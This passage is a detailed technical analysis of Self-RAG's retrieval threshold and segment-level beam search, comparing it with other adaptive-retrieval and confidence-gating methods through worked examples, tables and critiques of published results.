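At δ = 0.5, the program retrieved for 23.0% of the questions that needed it and about 21% of those that did not. The share of correct decisions, averaged over the two groups, was 51.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. (The appendix lists this figure as "precision", but its precision and recall columns appear to be swapped.) GPT-4 could often tell the two groups apart. When simply asked whether it needed to search, it decided correctly on 76.0% of a 500-question sample.

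The share of correct retrieval decisions is a poor basis for choosing the threshold. Never retrieving is the correct decision for 54.4% of questions, because most questions are easy, but it gives an accuracy of only 50.7%. Always retrieving is the wrong decision for more than half of the questions, but it gives the best accuracy, 64.3%.

Retrieval did no overall harm on the easy questions either. The published totals imply that Self-RAG answered about 91.5% of them correctly with passages and 88.2% without. Perfect retrieval decisions would therefore have saved computing time in this test without improving the answers much. The appendix removes the bias towards frequent retrieval from the count of decisions but not from match accuracy.

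When retrieval depended on the token the model emitted, the model almost never retrieved, yet its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than without retrieval. That difference is about 39 answers, far more than the few retrievals could explain, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

### Probabilities or their logarithms

Another reason for caution about these thresholds is that Self-RAG's released code appears to compute the ratio from the logarithms of the two probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Zhang and colleagues followed Self-RAG's settings and may have used that code.

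Putting logarithms into the same ratio could change the score a lot. If "yes" has probability 0.3 and "no" has 0.7, their natural logarithms are −1.20 and −0.36, and the ratio becomes −1.20 / −1.56 = 0.77 instead of 0.30. With the probabilities swapped, it becomes 0.23 instead of 0.70. The score therefore rises as "yes" becomes less likely.

Logarithms also bring the scores closer together when both tokens are improbable. With probabilities of 0.001 for "yes" and 0.0001 for "no", the correct ratio is 0.91, but the ratio of logarithms is 0.43. Swapping the two probabilities raises the ratio of logarithms only to 0.57. For the score to exceed 0.75 with "no" at 0.0001, the probability of "yes" would have to fall below one in a trillion. Almost every question would therefore score between 0.25 and 0.75, which matches the results in RetrievalQA, where a threshold of 0.25 led to retrieval for all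 2,785 questions and a threshold of 0.75 led to retrieval for none.

This match does not prove that the runs contained the error, because a model whose true ratios all happened to lie in the middle would give the same result. If the error was present, δ = 0.5 selected the questions where "yes" was *less* likely than "no", and the correct rule would have retrieved for about 77% of the difficult questions and 79% of the easy ones. The retrieval rates would then be very different, but still nearly the same for both groups. With or without the error, δ = 0.5 barely separates difficult questions from easy ones, but the percentages may not carry over to a program that implements the published formula.

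Anyone reusing the code can check for this by raising the probability of "yes" while holding that of "no" constant, and confirming that the score goes up.

### Is the need for tuning a flaw?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Self-RAG's effectiveness depends largely on tuning the threshold, which they consider a weakness of such methods. Asai and colleagues present the adjustable threshold as a designed feature. A task that demands factual accuracy needs frequent retrieval and an essay about a personal experience needs little, so a user can run the same model for both by changing the threshold. On this view, if a method retrieves too rarely at δ = 0.75, the cause is the user's setting.

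The figures support part of this defence. The summary chart in *RetrievalQA* shows Self-RAG at δ = 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the recommended 0.2. Every question passed the threshold at 0.25, so every question would also have passed at 0.2. Self-RAG would then have scored 31.9%, the same as with constant retrieval, instead of falling to 10.6%.

But at that setting, Self-RAG would have retrieved for all 2,785 questions, including the 1,514 that it could mostly answer without retrieval. A user who wanted fewer searches would have to raise δ, and at δ = 0.5 Self-RAG selected questions about as well as random choice would. It retrieved for 21.8% of all questions and achieved 53.2% accuracy, while retrieving for the same share at random would be expected to give 53.7%.

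A useful control has to change how often the model retrieves and direct retrieval to where it helps most. Self-RAG's threshold clearly does the first, but on RetrievalQA it did not do the second. RetrievalQA is a hard test for this token because every question asks for a fact, whereas the token's training labels mainly distinguish requests that call for facts from requests that don't. The same threshold might select well on a mixture of factual questions and creative writing. The retrieval token in mR2AG, the image-question model, made that kind of distinction almost perfectly, although its test data made the task easy.

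### Choosing δ on held-out data

The best threshold depends on how much retrieval helps on the questions, how well the base model answers them without it, and how much computation retrieval requires. Self-RAG needs computation beyond the search itself because the model generates a separate continuation for each passage. In RetrievalQA, the average question is 13 tokens long, and its five passages add about 510 tokens to the input.

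Thresholds tuned in one setting often fail to carry over to another. *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rebuilt MetaRAG, a different system that uses a confidence threshold to trigger more retrieval and revision. The original researchers had found 0.4 to be best, but in the reproduction, answer quality peaked at 0.2 and dropped again at 0.1. The best value changed even though the method was the same, so a value copied from a paper about a different model deserves even less trust.

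The alternative is to choose δ using sample questions that resemble the intended use and have known answers. For short answers, this takes only two runs per question, one with retrieval and one without, because the threshold only selects between the two answers. A program can then calculate the result for every δ from those runs. Long answers need a new run for each δ, because an early retrieval changes what the model writes later.

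Suppose a sample of 500 questions gives these results, grouped by the normalised probability of "yes":

| Normalised p(yes) | Questions | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 150 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

For each threshold δ, the number of correct answers is the sum of the "without" column for groups below δ and the "with" column for groups above it. The last column below subtracts a tenth of a correct answer for each retrieval, assuming the user would give up one correct answer to avoid ten retrievals.

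| Setting | Retrieved | Correct | Correct minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 (always) | 500 | 335 | 285 |
| δ = 0.2 | 300 | 345 | 315 |
| δ = 0.4 | 200 | 340 | 320 |
| δ = 0.6 | 100 | 320 | 310 |
| Never | 0 | 280 | 280 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.2 if retrieval is free, but 0.4 is better at the assumed cost. The token also selects questions well in this example. Retrieving for 200 random questions would give an expected 302 correct answers (280 + 0.4 × 55), compared with 340 at δ = 0.4. A user should make this comparison before relying on the threshold. If the two numbers are about equal, as they were in RetrievalQA, δ only sets the amount of retrieval, and always or never retrieving is simpler.

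Some users have a fixed limit on retrievals instead of a price. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025), which studies a different retrieval signal, describes how to set a threshold from the distribution of scores on a development set. To retrieve for 20% of questions, the user sorts the scores and sets δ to the value that 20% of them exceed, which is 0.6 in the example. This method needs no reference answers, so the user can apply it to a log of real requests. It guarantees that retrievals stay within the limit only while new requests resemble the old ones.

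The same work reports accuracy, retrieval rate and added delay for each threshold, and computes 95% confidence intervals for accuracy by repeatedly resampling the questions. The intervals matter because accuracy often differs very little between neighbouring thresholds. In the example, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 differ by five correct answers in one group of 100 questions. If retrieval corrected 15 answers in that group and spoiled 10, the standard error of the difference is about five, as large as the difference. A user could then reasonably choose 0.4 and avoid 100 retrievals.

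A coarse grid of thresholds can miss the whole useful range. Between 0.25 and 0.5, retrieval on RetrievalQA's difficult questions dropped from 100% to 23.0%. Placing the test values at percentiles of the observed scores, for example where 10%, 20% and 30% of questions would trigger retrieval, avoids this problem. The measured accuracy of the best-scoring threshold tends to be too high, as does a winning critique score, and a second sample not used to choose the threshold gives a fairer estimate.

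## Other confidence signals for deciding when to retrieve

On RetrievalQA, using Self-RAG's Retrieve token to select questions for retrieval worked about as well as selecting them at random. Most alternatives have the model answer without passages and then measure its confidence in that answer. This takes longer than reading one token's probability, but it bases the decision on the model's knowledge rather than the type of question.

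Confidence is still not quite the right quantity. Let a₀ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly from memory, and a₁ the probability that it does so with passages. What matters is the difference:

gain = a₁ − a₀

A confidence score estimates only a₀. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of correctly answering each of two questions. Retrieved passages raise it to 80% for one, but the collection contains nothing about the other. A confidence threshold would trigger retrieval for both questions or neither, although retrieval helps with only one. Low confidence predicts the gain from retrieval well when a₁ is roughly the same for every question.

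### Confidence in a draft answer

Open-RAG, the Llama 2 system that Islam and colleagues built largely on Self-RAG's training data, keeps the retrieval tokens but uses them differently. The program adds the "no retrieval" token to the input, which makes the model write a complete answer from memory. It then computes one of two scores from the probabilities p₁ to p_m of the answer's tokens:

- the lowest probability, min(p₁, …, p_m)
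- the geometric mean, (p₁ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

If the score is below a threshold γ, the program retrieves passages and the model answers again. A higher γ therefore means more retrieval, the opposite of Self-RAG's δ. (Islam and colleagues describe the effect of γ the other way round in their results, which contradicts their own rule.)

Suppose a four-token answer has probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95. The minimum is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.67, so at γ = 0.5 only the minimum triggers retrieval. Adding six tokens with a probability of 0.95 each raises the geometric mean to 0.83 and leaves the minimum at 0.30. Using the geometric mean can therefore miss one doubtful name in a long sentence. The minimum never rises as an answer gets longer, so using it makes retrieval more likely for long answers.

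Islam and colleagues compared both draft scores with the retrieval token's probability on PopQA, PubHealth and TriviaQA. The draft scores gave higher accuracy at any given retrieval rate. Accuracy rose steadily with the geometric mean on all three datasets, but not with the token's probability. On PubHealth, skipping retrieval for the most confident answers beat constant retrieval by about one point. These results come from one system, and the gains are small. Open-RAG's main results use constant retrieval, so its overall lead over Self-RAG does not come from skipping retrieval.

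When a question does need retrieval, the model has to write two answers. *Retrieval as a Decision* describes a version that needs no training and uses less computation because it stops the draft after the first k tokens. It offers three measures of uncertainty: disagreement between sampled drafts, the gap between the two largest logits, and entropy, which is −Σ p ln p. With only two possible tokens, entropy is 0.33 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they are equal. However, a short draft may end before the model reaches the uncertain part of the answer.

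### Choosing between search and written-out knowledge

When a program skips retrieval, the model normally has to answer straight away. *Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model first write a background paragraph from memory and then answer using it. The program therefore chooses between two sources of knowledge, Wikipedia and the model itself.

To label each training question, they collected five retrieved passages and five paragraphs written by the model, then ranked all ten by how probable each made the correct answer. The label was whichever source supplied most of the top five. These labels reflect what helped the model itself, unlike Self-RAG's, which came from GPT-4. How often the model's own knowledge was the better source varied widely between models. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a set of conversations about Wikipedia topics, it was better for 13% of examples with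 Llama 2, 32% with Qwen2.5 and 55% with Phi-3.5. This supports the argument by Islam and colleagues that one model's labels are a poor guide to another's needs.

The trained model names a source immediately after a special token that marks the end of the question. Wu and colleagues consider this marker necessary for the source tokens to receive much probability. In Self-RAG, as described above, an ordinary word often takes most of it. The program then combines the source token's probability with a record of similar questions:

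1. After training, it runs the model on the training questions again and notes which source made the correct answer more probable.
2. It stores each result with the model's hidden state, a list of numbers from one of its middle layers, at the end of the question.
3. For a new question, it finds the 30 stored questions with the most similar hidden states. The share that favoured Wikipedia is p_D.
4. It multiplies p_D by the model's probability for the Wikipedia token, p_M, and retrieves if the product exceeds a threshold τ.

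If p_M is 0.5 and 24 of the 30 neighbours favoured Wikipedia, the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the program retrieves, whereas if only three did, the product is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and it does not. Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.1 for Llama 2 and 0.2 for the other two models on every dataset. A τ of 0.2 is stricter than Self-RAG's δ of 0.2, because two values of 0.4 each exceed 0.2 but their product is 0.16.

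The stored record is easy to inspect or edit, and cutting it from about 50,000 questions to 1,000 lowered performance only slightly.

Wu and colleagues compared their system with a selective-retrieval baseline trained on answers written with and without passages. The baseline retrieved whenever the probability of its retrieval token exceeded 0.2. The table gives average accuracy on PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, with the share of questions that triggered retrieval in brackets. The baseline figure for Qwen2.5 is calculated from the reported relative improvement.

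| Base model | Selective baseline | Self-Routing RAG, always retrieving | Self-Routing RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 59.7% (86%) | 63.4% (100%) | 64.8% (64%) |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 68.2% (92%) | 68.4% (100%) | 69.6% (55%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 65.5% (85%) | 66.3% (100%) | 68.6% (67%) |

The baseline skipped 8% to 15% of retrievals and was almost exactly as accurate as the same model retrieving every time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it could not reliably identify questions that need no search. It had some success, since skipping those retrievals did no harm on average. But it still made many retrievals it could have skipped, and it gained almost no accuracy from avoiding harmful ones.

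The middle column helps separate the effect of better training from that of better decisions. With Llama 2, Self-Routing RAG beat the baseline by 5.1 points, and it still led by 3.7 when it retrieved every time. Choosing a source added the other 1.4. It added 1.2 points with Phi-3.5 and 2.3 with Qwen2.5.

Most of that benefit seems to come from distinguishing between types of task. The Llama 2 version retrieved for 96% of PopQA questions and 89% of TriviaQA questions, but only 40% on PubHealth and 29% on ARC-Challenge. Based on the published scores, always searching on PopQA and TriviaQA and never on the other two would have averaged 65.1%, slightly more than the system's 64.8%. A user would need to know the right source for each dataset to apply that rule, whereas Self-Routing RAG selected sources using a single threshold.

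Within each dataset, its choices were only a little better than chance. Its average AUROC for predicting whether retrieved passages would help more than written-out knowledge was 0.570, or 0.534 without the stored record, while Self-RAG's was 0.497, about the same as guessing. That agrees with the RetrievalQA results, although the comparison is a little unfair because Self-RAG was never trained to write out its knowledge.

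The time saved also depends on the search system. Writing a paragraph took about one second, while searching Wikipedia took five to ten seconds per question in this set-up. If a search took less than a second, using the model's own knowledge would be slower than retrieving.

### Simple estimates and elaborate systems

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were recently published systems, and 27 were general-purpose uncertainty estimates, such as the highest entropy of any token in a draft answer. The comparison did not include Self-RAG, so it does not directly test Self-RAG's Retrieve token.

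The table shows match accuracy for two of the published systems and one simple estimate, with the average number of model calls and searches per question in brackets. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. DRAGIN searches when important words in the draft have low probability, and rewrites the query each time.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
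|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6% (1.0, 0) | 63.6% (1.0, 0) | 31.8% (1.0, 0) |
| Always retrieve | 49.6% (1.0, 1.0) | 61.0% (1.0, 1.0) | 37.4% (1.0, 1.0) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6% (2.0, 0.98) | 62.8% (1.5, 0.54) | 45.4% (5.2, 2.64) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (4.5, 2.24) | 66.6% (4.1, 2.06) | 45.6% (5.8, 2.92) |
| Highest entropy | 50.6% (1.7, 0.73) | 65.0% (1.2, 0.22) | 37.6% (2.0, 0.95) |

On TriviaQA, the entropy rule used about a tenth as many searches as DRAGIN, and its accuracy was within two points of DRAGIN's. With 500 questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so many of the differences in the first two columns are too small to rank the methods.

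On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts, both elaborate systems beat the simple uncertainty estimates by about eight points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the two approaches comparable on such questions, which is too generous for this dataset. The elaborate systems probably lead because they can search more than once, using what they found to look for the next fact. The entropy rule allows only one search and used it for 95% of these questions, so a better estimate of uncertainty could hardly have closed the gap.

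The simple estimates more consistently predicted whether the model's answer from memory was correct. The average entropy of the draft had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74 on all six datasets. DRAGIN's ranged from 0.46 to 0.58. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, reached 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its scores tended to indicate more confidence in wrong answers than in correct ones.

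Several confidence estimates sample multiple answers and check how much they agree. Their published call counts equal one draft plus one answer after each retrieval, so they appear to leave out the extra samples, and the reported efficiency needs to be corrected. Entropy does not have this problem because it needs only a single draft.

### What the probabilities let a threshold control

A threshold can adjust retrieval smoothly only if the scores are spread out. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Know When You're Wrong* with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. The model answers from memory, and the program then asks it whether the answer is correct. The confidence score is p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)), the same form as Self-RAG's retrieval ratio. If the score is below τ, the program retrieves passages, gets a new answer and keeps whichever answer has the higher confidence.

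They tested the released model and a version they fine-tuned with ordinary next-token training to improve its calibration. Gains are in percentage points over answering without retrieval.

| τ | Released model: retrieved | Gain | Fine-tuned model: retrieved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
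| Always | 100% | 17.8 | 100% | 19.8 |

Moving τ across almost its whole range changed the released model's retrieval rate by less than six percentage points, while the fine-tuned model's rate went from 1.6% to about 84%. (Xie and colleagues also report 83.8% at τ = 0.8, which is inconsistent with a slightly lower rate at 0.9.) At τ = 0.7, the fine-tuned model achieved 95% of the gain from constant retrieval with 58% of the searches.

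The released model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so few questions had scores between the tested thresholds. Xie and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which keeps raising the probability of whatever earns a slightly higher reward. Self-RAG's generator learned by next-token prediction, so it would not have this problem, but many newer models finish training with reinforcement learning.

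The released model's scores were poorly calibrated but still useful. Retrieving for a random 25% of questions would be expected to gain 4.4 points, about half of what the model gained by using its scores. When Xie and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence, the top six all had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimal places, but accuracy rose from 45% in the lowest of those six to 94% in the highest. The ranking was informative, but thresholds up to 0.9 could not separate these groups.

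*Know Before You Fetch* (2026) points out that a threshold rule depends only on how the scores rank the questions. Setting τ at a percentile of the observed scores, as described above for δ, should therefore have given the released model a wider range, although no threshold can separate tied scores. Fine-tuning spread out the scores and also raised their AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.908. Xie and colleagues had included TriviaQA training questions in the fine-tuning data, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

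Calibration can also get worse over the course of a single answer. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026), a correction fitted to confidence scores from before any retrieval still helped after one and two rounds of retrieval. After three rounds, the corrected scores were worse than the uncorrected ones for all three models. Systems like Self-RAG may have the same problem, because they apply one threshold before every segment even though the model has more evidence at each step.

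### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial services do not provide usable token probabilities, but a program can still ask the model how confident it is. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) did this with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold chosen on separate questions, the program fetched up to five passages and asked again.

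The averages below cover 500 questions from each of six datasets for all three models. The random rule retrieved for the same number of questions as the confidence rule.

| Rule | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Random choice | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Stated confidence | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |

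The confidence rule used 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval but 28.2% more tokens, because requesting a provisional answer added more tokens than omitting passages saved. It suits a user who pays mainly for searches rather than model use.

The confidence rule's advantage in F1 is less certain than the averages suggest. Of the 18 comparisons with constant retrieval, one for each combination of model and dataset, only three were statistically significant, and one of those favoured constant retrieval. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5 retrieved for every question under the confidence rule and still scored 0.015 higher than in the constant-retrieval run. Because both runs retrieved every time, better selection cannot explain that difference, which is almost as large as the overall gain of 0.016. Some of the overall gain probably reflects other differences between the runs.

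A more direct test compared confidence with the benefit of retrieval on each question. Low confidence predicted that retrieval would improve the answer with an AUROC of 0.628, modestly better than chance. The stated confidence values were poorly calibrated, with expected calibration errors between 0.43 and 0.53, and were hard to compare between models. With the same threshold of 1.0, GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.5% of questions and Gemini for 62.8%, because GPT-5.5 almost never reported complete certainty.

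### When the model knows very little

Confidence can fail on the questions where retrieval is most useful. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. It defined confidence as the gap in probability between the two most likely options and used AUROC to measure how well that gap predicted a correct answer without retrieval.

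| Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions, confidence was no better than guessing. Entropy, agreement between samples and stated confidence did no better in a smaller test, and methods for correcting the scores raised the AUROC to at most 0.507. The best threshold led to retrieval for every question.

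Lucky guesses may explain much of this. The questions have ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. If the model knew 5.3% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 14.8%, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be luck. No measure of confidence can predict which guesses will be right. But She and colleagues found a similar weakness in five much larger models that scored between 30.5% and 57.5% without retrieval. Their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.41 to 0.61 on MedXpertQA. For two of the five, stated confidence was also little better than chance, or worse, on the easier MedQA questions, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

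She and her colleagues recommend always retrieving in medicine unless someone has checked the confidence scores on the kind of question the system will answer. This is sensible when missing a fact is worse than waiting for a search.

### Training a token on the model's own mistakes

The poor results for Self-RAG's Retrieve token do not rule out trained tokens in general. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to emit a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The reward depended on both the answer and the marker:

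| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

These rewards imply a threshold for emitting the marker. If the model has a probability q of being right and the marker does not change its answer, emitting the marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or q < 0.57. Whoever trains the model can move this threshold by changing the rewards, but users cannot move it afterwards as easily as they can change δ.

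When the marker appeared, a small classifier used the model's hidden states to decide whether to retrieve. On the development questions, this process selected 88.2% of the wrong answers for retrieval, compared with 15.1% before training. Of the answers it selected, 83.2% were wrong. Like the source labels in Self-Routing RAG, the training signal came from the model's own successes and failures. Self-RAG's Retrieve token chose poorly which factual questions to retrieve for, and the lack of such a signal probably explains this better than the use of a token does.

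## Searching over candidate sentences, step by step

When the program retrieves, it gets several passages and cannot tell in advance which one will lead to the best sentence. Self-RAG therefore writes a sentence from each passage, scores the results and keeps more than one of them for a while. This is segment-level beam search, and the partial answers that the program keeps are the beam. Asai and colleagues keep two partial answers (the beam width, B) and use five passages (K) by default. Each round of the search goes as follows:

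1. The program checks the Retrieve token against the threshold δ.
2. If the token passes, the retriever fetches K passages, using the request and the latest segment as its query.
3. The model handles each passage separately. It judges the passage's relevance, writes the next segment, and then judges that segment's support and usefulness.
4. The program turns the token probabilities into critique scores and computes one ranking score for each candidate.
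5. It keeps the B best candidates, each attached to the text that came before it.
6. It starts again from each surviving partial answer, pools all the new candidates and keeps the best B of them.

The search ends when the answers are complete or reach a maximum number of segments, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. If the Retrieve token does not pass the threshold, the model writes a single continuation without a passage and rates only its usefulness.

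For the question "Who directed Scarface?", one passage might support a sentence about Howard Hawks and the 1932 film, and another a sentence about Brian de Palma and the 1983 film. The model writes each candidate from only one passage, so it can't easily produce a fully supported sentence about both films, but it can cover them in two successive segments. Wang and colleagues consider Self-RAG's judgements most valuable in answers with several steps, because a system that never checks its intermediate steps carries an early error through to the end.

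The model decodes greedily within a segment, so each passage yields exactly one candidate per partial answer, and all the variety comes from the passages. If two passages contain the same fact, two nearly identical sentences can fill both places in the beam. *PFE-SELF-RAG* (2026), a modified version of the method, makes this less likely by selecting relevant passages that also differ from one another.

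Greedy decoding should also give the same sentence every time, but in practice it does not always. In *【论文复现】SelfRAG*, a log of an attempt to reproduce the method, Wen Jin (2024) ran the llama and alpaca example with the released 7-billion-parameter model and the same passage. The model stopped after "Alpacas are considerably smaller than llamas", whereas in the original example it had copied the whole sentence. Small numerical differences between machines or software versions probably explain this, and they could also change which candidate wins when two have nearly equal scores.

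### The ranking formula

The ranking score adds the segment's own probability to the three weighted critique scores:

f = p(segment) + w_rel × s_rel + w_sup × s_sup + w_use × s_use

The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. Suppose three passages produce these candidates:

| Candidate | Segment probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
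| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 2.625 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The sum for A is 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.625. With a beam width of 2, the program keeps A and B and drops C.

C has the highest segment probability and the highest usefulness of the three, but it comes from a passage that the model rates as irrelevant. The segment probability measures how predictable the sentence is given that passage. A sentence that closely follows an off-topic passage can be very predictable, so the formula relies on the relevance score to lower its total.

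The usefulness score runs from −1 to 1, so with a weight of 0.5 it can move the total by as much as relevance or support can. The segment probability has no weight of its own, so a user who wants it to count for less has to raise the other three weights together.

Adding the scores also lets a high score offset a low one. A fourth candidate, D, with values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90 would score 2.60 and beat B, although its support score is less than a third of B's. *PFE-SELF-RAG* replaces the weighted sum with either a geometric mean or a Pareto front. The geometric mean drops sharply if any score is low. For relevance and support alone, it gives D 0.53 and B 0.92. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every score. On relevance and support, A and B are both on the front and C is not. If the comparison also included segment probability and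 usefulness, C would be on the front too, so the result depends on the choice of scores as well as the rule.

### Discarding candidates outright

The formula is a soft constraint because a low support score lowers a candidate's total score without removing the candidate. Asai and colleagues also describe a hard constraint, in which the program removes any candidate for which the model generates an undesirable token, such as "no support".

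C's support score of 0.10 could come from probabilities of 0.04 for full support, 0.12 for partial support and 0.84 for none. Greedy decoding then emits "no support", and the program discards C before ranking. The soft constraint gives the same result here because it ranks C last. If the search had produced only A and C, the soft constraint would have kept both, and an unsupported sentence could still have reached the final answer.

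A hard constraint goes back to using the single most probable token, so it throws away the information that the scores preserve. Compare two sentences:

| Full support | Partial support | No support | Emitted token | Support score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | No support | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Partially supported | 0.45 |

The filter removes the first sentence and keeps the second, even though the first has the higher support score. This may suit a user who mainly wants to avoid unsupported claims, because the first sentence is more likely to have no support at all.

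The filter can also remove every candidate, and Asai and colleagues do not specify what should happen then. A program could fetch more passages, let the model answer from memory, or decline to answer, with very different results for the user. The filter can only act on sentences that have a support token, so it would have caught the false sentence about Rory Tapner but not the two about Sergei Bodrov that had none.

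The two kinds of constraint also work well together, as in mR2AG, which filtered paragraphs by the relevance token and then ranked the rest by that token's probability.

### How long sentences affect the score

The probability of a segment is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every added token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token segment has a probability of 0.59, and a 30-token segment about 0.04. Using these raw values would give the shorter segment an advantage of 0.55, as much as a large difference in support.

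The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean, as in one of Open-RAG's draft scores. This gives 0.9 for both sentences. The values in the A/B/C example are realistic only if they are length-normalised. If all three sentences have 30 tokens, the raw probability of A is 0.60^30, or about two in ten million, and the probability term disappears from all three totals:

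| Candidate | f, length-normalised | f, raw probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.625 | 2.025 |
| B | 2.44 | 2.040 |
| C | 1.40 | 0.700 |

B now scores higher than A. A beam width of 2 still keeps both, but a program that keeps only the best candidate would return B instead of A.

The term appears in the paper as p(y_t | x, d, y_<t), which taken literally is the raw value. Every published Self-RAG evaluation command turns on a switch called "use_seqscore", but the instructions that Asai and colleagues released with their code do not define the score. The code probably normalises by length, since the switch would otherwise have almost no effect for sentences of ordinary length. Dividing by length is also standard practice. For example, the beam search function in vLLM, the software they use to run the model, divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. Self-RAG's search over segments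 is a separate procedure, though, so this does not show what its script does.

A user can check whether the score is length-normalised or raw by scoring the same 30-token sentence with the switch on and off. If turning the switch on raises the total by about 0.9, the score is length-normalised, and if it raises the total by 0.04 or less, the score is raw. If the total falls, the program is adding a log-probability without converting it back to a probability. If it adds the average log-probability per token, the gap between A and B on this term would be 0.41 instead of 0.20, which would give fluency about twice the influence.

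Even a normalised score may depend on which tokens the program counts. Asai and colleagues define a segment as including its reflection tokens. If the probability term includes them too, a sentence scores slightly higher when the model assigns a high probability to its judgement, even if that judgement is "no support". This hardly matters in a 30-token sentence, but in a three-word answer with three reflection tokens, half of the tokens in the average are judgements.

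### Combining scores across segments

From the second segment on, the program compares partial answers that have several segment scores each. Suppose it adds those scores. A starts with 2.625 and its best continuation scores 2.0, for a total of 4.625. B starts with 2.44 and its two best continuations score 2.5 and 2.3, for totals of 4.94 and 4.74. The program keeps both of B's continuations, although A was ahead after the first segment. With a beam width of 1, it would have dropped B after that segment and never found either of them.

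Asai and colleagues say that the search returns the best sequence, without giving the rule for combining segment scores. Ordinary beam search adds log-probabilities, because probabilities multiply along a sequence. The ranking score f is not a probability, so that reasoning does not carry over, and several rules are plausible. They can disagree:

| Scores of successive segments | Sum | Average | Product | Last segment only |
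|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 3.4, 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.44 | 1.6 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |

The sum and the product both rank the long answer first, even though each of its sentences is weaker than the average sentence in the other two. Between two answers of equal length, the product ranks the one with more even scores higher. The average removes the advantage of length, but a program that uses it may return a single excellent sentence when the user wanted a full explanation. If only the last score counted, an answer with a badly supported opening could win.

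In long answers, it is also hard to compare segments written with a passage to those written without one. A segment without a passage has no relevance or support score. If the program treats these missing scores as zero, the segment can score at most 1.5, against 3.5 for a segment with a passage. A fluent, useful sentence that needs no evidence, such as a short introduction, could score 0.90 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4, the same as C, and rank below almost any sentence written from a relevant passage. Running the program in always-retrieve mode, as Asai and colleagues did for ASQA, avoids the problem.

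The published algorithm has branches only for "yes" and "no", so it is also unclear how to handle the value "continue". The most natural reading of "continue" is that the model keeps writing from the same passage. A program could score each of the resulting sentences separately or treat them as one long segment. If it treats them as one segment, the search has fewer opportunities to switch to a better passage.

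### Usefulness before the answer is finished

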